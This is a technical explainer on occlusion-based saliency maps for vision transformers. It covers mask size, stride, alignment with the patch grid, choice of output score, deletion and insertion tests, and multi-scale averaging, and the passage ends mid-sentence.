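# Occlusion-based saliency maps for vision transformers: sliding masks, mask sizes and what the maps can show

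## Vision transformers, saliency maps and the idea of covering part of an image

An occlusion-based saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to a computer vision model's output. To make one, a researcher covers a small square of the image, runs the model again and records how far the output falls, then moves the square and repeats until it has passed over the whole image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the method for convolutional networks, the dominant image models of the time. Researchers now also apply it to vision transformers, a later design, to explain why a model gave an image a certain label and to find what activates particular features inside the model.

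### How a vision transformer processes an image

Transformers began as language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens, roughly one per word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the design to images by treating small square patches like words. Their training images measured 224 by 224 pixels, so patches of 16 by 16 pixels formed a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colour channels. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector, which is the patch's token. Several later transformer families kept the same grid, as Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) note in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*.

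Tokens alone don't record where their patches were in the image, so the model adds to each one a learned vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the patch's place in the grid. At the start of training, these vectors hold no information about two-dimensional position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Painting a patch black changes its token but doesn't remove it, and the position embedding stays the same.

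An additional token, the class token, does not correspond to any patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so any information it contains about a particular image must come from the patch tokens.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size of the model. Each layer begins with self-attention. From every token the model computes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values:

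$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Token $i$ receives a mixture of information from the entire image, in proportions that depend on the image's content. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small neural network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the existing token instead of replacing it (a residual connection), which helps the token retain information about its own patch through the layers.

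After the last transformer layer, a classification layer maps the class token to one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The probability of "dog" falls when the logit for "dog" falls, but also when the logit for "cat" rises, so maps of probability drops and logit drops can differ for the same picture.

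Each unit in a convolutional network responds only to a limited area of the image, and that area widens from layer to layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used gradients on 32 images to estimate the effective receptive fields of convolutional networks and vision transformers, meaning the parts of the input that actually affect a given activation. The fields stayed local and grew gradually in ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, but became much more global about halfway through the layers of vision transformers. Even the lowest transformer layers had some heads with long-range attention as well as local ones, although large models trained only on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, did not develop the local ones.

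The same study found that a token in the final layer still resembled the patch at its own location more than patches elsewhere. A late token is therefore still tied to one location in the image, although it also contains information from far outside it. Covering one square can alter every token, and strong activity at one position does not establish that its cause lies there.

Many newer transformers depart from this plan. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested five families that restrict attention to local windows, shrink the token grid in deeper layers, mix in convolutions or replace the softmax formula. None has a class token. The original layout is still a common test case. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which is mainly about language models, uses the Base model with 196 patch tokens for its one image example.

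### Saliency maps and the ways to make them

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it matters to one chosen output of a model, most often the score of one class. "Matters" can mean several things, and the main families of methods differ in which of these they measure.

Gradient methods measure the effect of a tiny change in each pixel by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, add up the channels of a late layer's activation grid, with more weight for channels that have a larger average gradient for the class. In a vision transformer, the patch tokens, arranged by position, form this grid. Attention-based methods such as attention rollout multiply the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. Relevance propagation distributes the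 class score backwards, layer by layer, until every patch has a share, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to transformers. Masking methods alter the image and record how the output changes. The simplest uses a sliding square. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead uses many random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class score of the masked image.

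A transformer's attention weights are easy to display because the model already computes them, but the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention is not specific to a class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, attention rollout produces the same map whether the researcher wants to explain the dog or the cat.

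Relevance propagation, unlike the sliding mask, conserves relevance. The relevance in each layer adds up to the same total, so the patch scores divide the class score among them, although in practice some of the total goes to constant terms inside the network. The method needs only one backward pass, but someone has to derive a rule for every type of operation in the model. Masking requires only access to the model's output. According to *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), it is the most portable family of methods and the one that needs the most computation. A mask of one patch, moved one patch at a time, takes 196 runs of the model on top of the run on the intact image. That much computation can be prohibitive for the largest models but is modest for a classifier with 86 million parameters.

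*HiLRP* also makes a sharper criticism, that gradient and masking methods conserve nothing and so leave unspecified what their scores represent. This seems too strong for the sliding mask, where each score is exactly how far the output fell when a particular square was covered with a particular fill. However, the scores can't simply be added up, because the drops for two squares, measured separately, need not sum to the drop from covering both.

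Because saliency can mean so many things, maps from different methods often conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method relies on assumptions and that a heat map can be interpreted only alongside the choices behind it, such as what replaces missing content. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that any one method is faulty, but it does mean that an image has no single saliency map.

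### The grey square of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus asked whether an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly has picked out the object or is relying on the surroundings. Their network was convolutional, with eight layers, and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1000 classes. They moved a grey square across an image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the total activity of one fifth-layer feature map, which is the grid of responses from a single learned filter. They chose the filter that responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

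The first of three example images contained a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" and the activity of the feature map both dropped sharply. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was in view. In the second image, of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the bodywork, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, which held several objects, the strongest feature responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog.

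Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does localise objects. Their evidence is weak for classifiers in general, because it consists of three examples from one network that is now of historical interest, with no count of how often background would have decided the label. The car and the third image are still useful because, in both, the map for an internal feature disagreed with the map for the class, so neither map could be used in place of the other. The same distinction applies to transformers, where researchers now make such maps for features extracted by sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's activations into simpler components).

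The method has changed little. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early variant that used random pixel values instead of grey. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues still defines occlusion as sliding a grey or zero-valued mask across the image and recording the drop in class probability.

### Faithful and plausible maps

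The Pomeranian map is convincing partly because a person would have pointed to the face too, which is a poor reason to trust it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images.

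They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation. Human ratings cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

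A faithful saliency map does not always highlight the object, so checking whether the bright area falls on the object can be misleading. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that has learned to detect cows by the grass. A faithful map of that classifier highlights the grass and would therefore score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the cow. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) notes that a faithful map can also cover only a small part of the object, because a few regions may be enough for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and type of input.

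### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two tests of saliency maps that don't rely on human judgment. In the deletion test, the researcher removes parts of the image in order of their saliency score, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map is good, the probability should fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores parts in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

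Suppose an image consists of three patches, which show a dog's head, its body and some grass, and suppose a model gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Patches in view | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.90 |
| head, body | 0.85 |
| head | 0.70 |
| body, grass | 0.40 |
| grass | 0.20 |
| none | 0.10 |

A map that ranks head first, body second and grass third produces the deletion curve 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10. With straight lines between the points, the area under it is about 0.37. The reverse ranking produces 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.10 and an area of about 0.68. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion. The first map therefore scores better on both, since its insertion curve is 0.10, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, with an area of about 0.68, against 0.37 for the reverse ranking.

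The areas match because inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order, provided both use the same fill. In practice the fills often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted regions by painting them a constant colour rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. They inserted regions onto a blurred copy of the image because a classifier may label an oval piece of the picture on a plain canvas as a balloon.

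The two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply concentrated maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, whereas insertion in its set-up starts from solid black. But Li and colleagues point out that deletion can also produce images unlike any in the model's training data, and the output may then change a great deal even when the removed pixels had little relevance.

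According to Jacovi and Goldberg, both tests, and heat maps in general, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails in the three-patch model, where removing the head lowers the output by 0.50 when the body and the grass are visible and by 0.60 when both are covered. A sliding mask the size of one patch measures only the 0.50 drop.

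## How a sliding-mask map is computed

Before making a map, a researcher chooses one model output to explain, a mask size, a stride (the distance the mask moves between positions) and a fill (what replaces the covered pixels, such as grey).

1. Run the model on the original image and record the chosen output.
2. Put the mask in the top-left corner and replace the pixels under it with the fill.
3. Run the model on this masked image and subtract the new output from the original one. The difference is the score drop.
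4. Restore the covered pixels, move the mask one stride to the right and run the model again. At the end of a row, return to the left edge and move down one stride.
5. When the mask has passed over the whole image, turn the list of score drops into a picture.

Write $f$ for the chosen output, $x$ for the image and $W_k$ for the square under the mask at its $k$-th position. The score drop is

$$d_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus W_k}),$$

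where $x_{\setminus W_k}$ is the image with that square filled in. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, and Sarpong and Commey define the method by the same subtraction.

Some maps show the class probability that remains with the square in place instead of the drop. Zeiler and Fergus plotted this quantity, and MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, still returns it. Important regions have low values in these maps, so a reader who mistakes one for a map of drops will take the important regions for unimportant ones.

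### From score drops to pixel scores

If the stride equals the mask size, each pixel lies under exactly one mask and gets the drop in the model's score for that mask, so the map is a coarse grid of mask-sized blocks. With a smaller stride, the masks overlap, and the researcher needs a rule for combining several drops at one pixel.

Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, averages the drops of all the masks that cover a pixel:

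$$S(p) = \frac{1}{|K(p)|} \sum_{k \in K(p)} d_k$$

Here $K(p)$ is the set of mask positions that cover pixel $p$. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used the same rule for convolutional networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. Their algorithm keeps a running sum and a count for every pixel, then divides the sum by the count at the end.

The other convention assigns each drop to the centre of its mask. An early version of MONAI divided the image into cells one stride wide, centred the mask on each cell, and interpolated the resulting grid to the size of the image. The mask size and the stride had to be both odd or both even so that the mask could be centred on a cell. MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* also computes one value per mask position and then enlarges the grid. MONAI now averages overlapping masks. By default it gives less weight to the edges of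 each mask, which puts it somewhere between the two conventions.

The choice between the centre convention and coverage averaging affects how far a small important region spreads on the map. Suppose a single patch matters and the mask moves one patch at a time. Every mask that covers the patch produces the full drop, so the centre convention produces a uniformly bright square as wide as the mask. Coverage averaging blurs that square by averaging over a window as wide as the mask. The patch then has the highest score, at least away from the border, but the bright area is almost twice as wide.

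Coverage averaging can give misleading scores near the border. Suppose an image has 4 by 4 patches, and covering the patch in row 2, column 2 lowers the output by 2.0, while covering any other patch has no effect. A 2 by 2 mask with a stride of one patch has nine positions. Four of them cover the important patch and give a drop of 2.0, while the other five give zero. The left-hand grid shows the average for each patch.

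$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 2.0 & 1.0 & 0 \\ 2.0 & 2.0 & 1.0 & 0 \\ 1.0 & 1.0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 1.0 & 2.0 & 1.0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1.0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The important patch correctly gets 2.0. Its right-hand neighbour gets 1.0, because two of the four masks that cover it also cover the important patch. But the top-left corner, which is irrelevant, also gets 2.0, because the only mask that covers it also covers the important patch. The corner is one of three irrelevant patches that the map can't distinguish from the important one.

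Letting the mask overhang the border fixes this. The mask then starts with only its bottom-right quarter inside the image and has 25 positions instead of nine, and every patch falls under exactly four of them. In the right-hand grid, the corner falls to 0.5 and the important patch is the only one at 2.0.

Captum places the first mask flush with the corner of the image, so only the last mask in each direction can run over the edge, and only if the stride doesn't fit the image. MathWorks' function centres the first mask on the corner by default, so masks at the edges are cut short. Its alternative setting skips any position where the mask would cross the border. On a 224-pixel image, the function's default mask of 45 pixels and stride of 22 would then leave a strip three pixels wide that no mask covers. But a mask that lies partly outside the image hides less of it, so objects at the border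 get a weaker test.

On a real image, the problem is confined to the edge. With 16-pixel patches, a 32-pixel mask and a stride of 16, it affects a frame only one patch wide, but that frame contains 52 of the 196 patches. A corner may look bright in the map only because something important lies next to it.

### Stride and the number of runs

A mask of size $m$ that starts flush with the corner of a square image of side $n$ has $\lceil (n-m)/s \rceil + 1$ positions along each side at stride $s$. The number of masked runs is the square of that. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

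| Mask size | Stride 16 | Stride 8 | Stride 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 196 | 729 | 43,681 |
| 32 pixels | 169 | 625 | 37,249 |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of masked images the model must process, and each mask size requires a separate set. Mokuwe and colleagues consider the pixel-by-pixel version infeasible for larger images and describe a coarser grid as the usual compromise. Processing masked images in batches saves time but does not reduce their number.

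The extra runs add less detail than one might expect. A smaller stride gives a map of higher resolution, as MathWorks notes, in the sense that the measurements are closer together, but each measurement still covers the whole mask. At stride 1, two neighbouring positions of a 32-pixel mask share 31 of their 32 columns, so their drops will usually be similar and the map will look smooth without locating anything more precisely.

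One set of runs is enough to compute a map for every class, because the classifier outputs scores for all classes on each run. MathWorks suggests comparing the maps of the top three classes when a prediction is uncertain, which takes no further runs if the researcher saved all the scores.

A researcher can also compute a map without masking every position. Mokuwe and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the drops measured so far, then used it to choose the next position and mask size and to fill in the unmeasured parts of the map. About 200 samples were typically enough on VGG16, a convolutional network. They report better results than with a regular grid, but they scored each map by the share of its saliency inside a box around the object, which tests whether the map is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

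### Alignment with the patch grid

A vision transformer divides the image into patches along a fixed grid, so the mask's position relative to that grid matters. A 16×16-pixel mask aligned with the grid covers exactly one 16×16-pixel patch. If the mask is shifted 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it covers a quarter of each of four patches. Each of those patches keeps 192 of its 256 pixels, and its token still carries most of the original content, along with an artificial edge where the fill begins.

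A patch-sized mask aligned with the patch grid removes all the content of one token's patch. When the same mask is shifted to overlap four patches, it removes only a small part of each. If the model needs only part of a patch to recognise what is there, the shifted mask may hardly lower the model's score, even though each of the four patches matters. The shifted mask can also cause the larger drop when a small detail lies where the four patches meet.

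With a 16-pixel mask and a stride of 8, only 196 of the 729 positions match a patch exactly. Another 364 cover half of each of two patches, and 169 cover a quarter of each of four. Because these three kinds of measurement alternate in a regular pattern, a map that combines them could show a ripple caused by the grid rather than the picture. The problem is smaller with larger masks. A 32-pixel mask aligned with the grid removes four whole patches, and one shifted by 8 pixels in both directions still removes one whole patch and parts of the eight around it.

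Choosing a mask size and stride that are both multiples of the patch size avoids the problem. At stride 1, fewer than one in 200 positions of a 32-pixel mask are aligned. The standard settings of general-purpose software aren't matched to the patch grid either. MathWorks' 45-pixel mask and 22-pixel stride don't fit a 16-pixel grid. MONAI's default mask is 16 pixels wide, but successive masks overlap by a quarter, so they start 12 pixels apart. The mask also fades out towards its edges, so even an aligned one leaves the rim of the patch partly visible.

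Convolutional networks do not divide their input into patches, so advice about stride from the older literature does not carry over directly to vision transformers. Token dropping leaves a patch's token out of the computation instead of repainting its pixels. It works only on whole patches, so it is always aligned with the patch grid.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

The output $f$ can be a class's logit, its probability, its log-probability or some quantity inside the model. For classifiers, MathWorks directs users to the softmax layer, which outputs probabilities, while Sarpong and Commey define $f$ as the logit. Captum accepts any function of the model that the researcher supplies.

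The table illustrates how much depends on this, using a model with only two classes, dog and cat. It lists four possible effects of a mask and the resulting drops for "dog". Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and all logarithms are natural.

| Effect of the mask | Dog logit | Cat logit | Logit drop | Probability drop | Log-probability drop | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens a confident "dog" | 10 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 3 |
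| Weakens an uncertain "dog" | 1 → −2 | 0 → 0 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 3 |
| Strengthens "cat" only | 1 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 3 |
| Weakens both equally | 1 → −2 | 0 → −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the probability is saturated and falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991, so a probability map would show almost nothing where the logit fell by 3. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches one. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help here, because it is just as flat near one. It helps only at low probabilities, where a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

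Saturation affects a sliding mask less than it affects a gradient, because the mask makes a large change to the image. If covering the whole dog lowered its logit from 10 to −2, the probability would drop by 0.88. Saturation is more of a problem with a small mask on an easy photograph, so a nearly blank probability map of such an image is not evidence that the model ignored the masked regions.

As the last two rows show, a logit map is blank where the mask changes the prediction by raising another class's logit, and bright where the mask lowers all the logits equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made before and after the softmax for an image of an elephant whose three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps made before the softmax looked alike, since similar features support each kind. They differed after the softmax, and showed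 that the model used the ears to tell the classes apart.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited the same weakness deliberately. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if $t$ depends on the image. They altered a VGG19 network so that $t$ depended on activity in the top-left cell of its last grid of activations. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner whatever the image showed, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. A sliding-mask map computed from logits would be vulnerable too, because covering that corner would change $t$. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a term, but it would not remove one either, since the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

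Log-odds avoid both problems. Zintgraf and colleagues used them, and in terms of the logits they are

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the log-odds, and the log-odds keep changing when the probability is close to one. However, a log-odds map, like a probability map, mixes evidence for the class with evidence about the other classes. It is suited to showing why the model chose this class over the others, while a logit map is closer to showing what in the image supports the class on its own.

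MONAI's documentation describes a softmax for models with several classes, but the code selects the function based on the number of colour channels in the image. For a greyscale scan, it therefore applies a separate sigmoid (a function that squeezes one number into the range from zero to one) to each class, so raising one class's score doesn't lower the others.

### Positive and negative drops

A positive drop means the output fell when the mask covered the region, so the region had supported the output. A negative drop means the output rose. Zintgraf and colleagues show both in a photograph of a cockatoo that a convolutional network labelled correctly. The bird's face supported the label, while parts of its body counted against it. They think the white body probably served as evidence for "white wolf", the network's second-ranked class. With logits, a negative drop means the class's own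 score rose, but with probabilities it may mean only that another class's score fell. The fill can also raise the output by itself, so a few weakly negative regions are not necessarily evidence against the class.

Many studies discard the sign of the scores. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map and rescale it to run from zero to one, so they can compare signed methods with methods that give only positive scores. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) moves a mask of zeros along EEG recordings and also uses absolute values.

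Suppose that covering the dog in a photograph lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.50, covering the grass lowers it by 0.10 and covering a cat raises it by 0.40. If the map uses absolute values, the cat becomes the second most important region, and a reader would assume that it supported "dog". A deletion test would remove the cat second, which would raise the probability and worsen the map's score, although the cat ranks last in the signed map. Absolute values can therefore show whether a region influences the prediction, but not whether it is evidence for the class.

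The order of averaging and taking absolute values also affects the map. If one mask over a pixel gives a drop of +1 and another gives −1, averaging first produces 0, while taking absolute values first produces 1. Rescaling removes the overall size of the effect, so a map whose largest drop is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose largest drop is 0.6.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared absolute and signed maps from gradient and class activation methods and found that they highlighted clearly different regions, especially on small images. It did not test occlusion, so it is unclear how often the sign would change how a sliding-mask map is interpreted.

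### Comparing feature vectors instead of class scores

A researcher can measure how far the mask moves a vector inside the model instead of using class scores. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, do this with the vector that enters the classification layer. They were concerned that a masked image looks unlike anything in the training data, so they combined masking with augmentations, the random rotations, colour shifts and similar changes that developers apply to training images.

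The method makes 32 augmented copies of the original image, runs them through the model and scales each resulting vector to length one. Principal component analysis, without the usual step of subtracting the mean, then finds a small set of perpendicular directions that captures most of these vectors. Those directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, span the reference subspace. For each mask $M$, the method repeats the process on augmented copies of the masked image and obtains a second matrix $V_M$. The score of the mask is

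$$r(M) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sigma_i(V^\top V_M)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of the matrix product. Each $\sigma_i$ is the cosine of one of the angles between the two subspaces. With a single angle $\theta$, the score is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, which is zero if the mask changes nothing and one if the two directions are perpendicular. With more angles the printed formula has no such fixed zero, since identical subspaces give $1 - n_c$, and only comparisons between masks have a clear meaning.

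The score is unsigned and not tied to any class. It shows that the model's internal representation of the image has changed, but not whether the change favours "dog" or "cat". This makes it useful when the model's label is wrong or when there is no class to explain.

Valois and colleagues place squares of 64 pixels at random points rather than sliding them across the image, favoring points where the gradient is large and discarding masks that overlap too much. Their algorithm then adds each mask's score to every pixel under it, but doesn't divide a pixel's total by the number of masks that covered it. A region can therefore look bright partly because many masks covered it, so the map reflects both the effect of masking and the gradient used to place the masks.

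They tested the variant on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with one convolutional network and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-V2. Averaged over the three models, it did slightly worse than the ordinary sliding mask on deletion (0.331 against 0.328) and insertion (0.539 against 0.549). It did better on their own measure, the fraction of pixels that must be restored before the feature vector nearly matches the original (0.231 against 0.251). Each method therefore did better on the metrics based on the output it measures, which is class probability for the sliding mask and the feature vector for the variant.

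In further tests on the convolutional network, results were already good with 256 masks but much worse without augmentation. Using 256 masks with 32 augmented copies each requires 8,192 masked runs per image, compared with 169 for a 32-pixel sliding mask at stride 16.

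## Mask size, and averaging maps made at several sizes

The best mask size depends on how large the important part of the image is, which a researcher usually doesn't know in advance. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) illustrated the problem with two pictures of a tennis ball on an empty background. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one picture and 84 in the other. Masks of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels were slid across both. With the large ball, the three smallest masks produced blank maps because they hid too little of it to change the class probability much. With the small ball, large masks produced a bright square bigger than the ball, and the square grew with the mask.

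The growth follows from geometry. A 53-pixel mask overlaps a 19-pixel ball while the mask's centre is within a stretch of 53 + 19 − 1 = 71 pixels, and it hides the ball completely along 35 of them. If the map assigns each drop to the centre of its mask, the bright area can therefore be almost four times as wide as the ball. Saturation may partly explain the blank maps, since the maps recorded changes in probability and not in the logit.

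### Tests on convolutional networks

Bansal and colleagues also tested mask size on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with four convolutional networks. They kept the stride at 3 pixels and compared the map from a 29-pixel mask with the maps from the other four sizes. Changing the mask size altered the maps more than changing the tested settings of two other methods altered theirs. Two of the networks had been trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixels, but their sliding-mask maps were not significantly more stable.

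Maps from masks of 52, 53 and 54 pixels looked almost identical, but their scores for locating the object varied, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean on the two ordinary networks. This variation reflects a weakness of the localisation score as much as of the mask. Bansal and colleagues warn that average scores over a whole dataset hide this kind of sensitivity in individual maps.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed occlusion maps to compare with their own method. They tried masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels, and recommend 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. This is a weak basis for a general rule, because they compared the maps by eye, for a single class ("tiger cat") on a convolutional network. They measured localisation error on the ImageNet validation set for the design choices within Grad-CAM itself, but report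 no such measurement for mask size. Smoothness is also poor evidence of a good map, because large overlapping masks produce smooth maps whatever the model has learned.

A master's thesis by Sakowicz (2022), *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, provides measurements for RISE, but not for a sliding mask. RISE builds its random masks from square cells. Sakowicz replaced the squares with the irregular polygons of a Voronoi diagram, in which each polygon contains the points closest to one randomly placed seed. The table shows results for 200 ImageNet images on ResNet-50, with a quarter of the cells visible in each run and 4,000 runs per map. The pointing score is the share of maps whose brightest point falls on the object.

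| Number of cells | Side of a square cell | Deletion, squares (lower is better) | Deletion, Voronoi | Pointing, squares (higher is better) | Pointing, Voronoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 pixels | 0.1120 | 0.1055 | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| 25 | 45 pixels | 0.1006 | 0.0994 | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| 49 | 32 pixels | 0.0939 | 0.0930 | 88.7% | 87.7% |
| 81 | 25 pixels | 0.0898 | 0.0895 | 90.3% | 87.3% |

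With square cells, both scores improved steadily as the cells shrank. The irregular shapes helped most with the largest cells and lowered the pointing score with the smallest. But larger cells also had more blurred edges, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

Sakowicz also reports that cells narrower than about a twelfth of the image, or 19 pixels, produced noisy maps unless RISE used more than 10,000 masks. This may not apply to a sliding mask, which measures each square directly. RISE instead estimates each cell's effect from random combinations, so it needs more runs when there are more cells. The finding that large masks produce coarse maps is more likely to apply to both methods.

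The thesis describes another problem, called feature slicing. In a photograph of several goldfish, Sakowicz gave each fish its own polygon, then added a seed so that an edge cut through the most salient fish. A different fish then became the most salient in the map. A sliding mask whose stride equals its size can cause a similar problem. An object across the boundary between two positions is never completely covered, so its drops may be too small. Overlapping positions reduce the problem, as random shifts of the grid do in RISE.

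### What size means on a patch grid

All these comparisons used convolutional networks, so they are only a rough guide to the best mask size for a vision transformer. Some studies of transformers have reused settings from convolutional networks. Valois and colleagues used the same 64-pixel mask for transformers as for their convolutional network. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) notes that RISE came with no recommended configuration for transformers. For two transformers with 16-pixel patches, the paper used 4,000 masks, the number recommended for the convolutional network VGG16, on the usual 7 by 7 grid.

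On a transformer, it helps to think of mask size in patches. The table gives figures for three mask sizes that recur below, assuming 16-pixel patches and masks that lie entirely inside the image.

| Mask size | Pixels covered | Patches touched | Patches covered completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 9 | 1, 2 or 4 | 0 |
| 17 pixels | 289 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| 65 pixels | 4,225 | 25 | 9, 12 or 16 |

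A 3×3-pixel mask changes at most 9 of a patch's 256 pixels, so at least 741 of the 768 numbers used to compute the patch's token stay the same. The unmasked pixels usually show the same fur or edge as the masked ones. The drop in the model's score is therefore likely to be small even when the patch matters a great deal, unless the model relies on a tiny detail such as the pupil of an eye.

A 17-pixel mask is slightly larger than a patch, but it covers one completely at only 1 in 64 positions. At the others, it covers only parts of four patches. The 35-pixel mask that Selvaraju and colleagues preferred doesn't fit the grid well either. Along each side, it covers two whole patches at a quarter of its possible alignments and one whole patch at the rest.

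A 65-pixel mask covers three or four whole patches along each side, and about 8% of a 224-pixel image. It can hide a dog's entire face and so detect evidence spread over many patches. But every position that hides the face gives a similar drop, so the map can't show whether the eyes or the muzzle mattered more.

A mask smaller than a patch can reveal some detail within the patch, because the matrix that produces the token has separate weights for every pixel, so covering different parts of the patch can have different effects. However, such a mask tests the effect of damaging a token's content, not of losing the token. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that gradient maps for a transformer with 16-pixel patches had a visible patchwise structure, and concluded that patch size limits their resolution. Those maps did not come from masking, so the finding doesn't settle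 whether a mask should ever be smaller than a patch.

### The multi-scale recipe

To avoid choosing a single mask size, researchers can make maps at several sizes and combine them. *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach in a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers recorded the EEG of six people as they looked at 2,000 photographs. They then trained one network to turn each recording into a vector and another to do the same for each image, so that matching pairs had a large dot product. They call this dot product compatibility, and their saliency maps show which parts of an image it depends on.

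For each pixel $p$ and mask size $m$, one method replaces the $m \times m$ square centred on $p$ with zeros and records the drop in compatibility. It uses masks 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 pixels wide, adds the six drops at each pixel and rescales the result for display.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted the recipe to models that predict how authentic people find an image. They used three sizes and took the mean:

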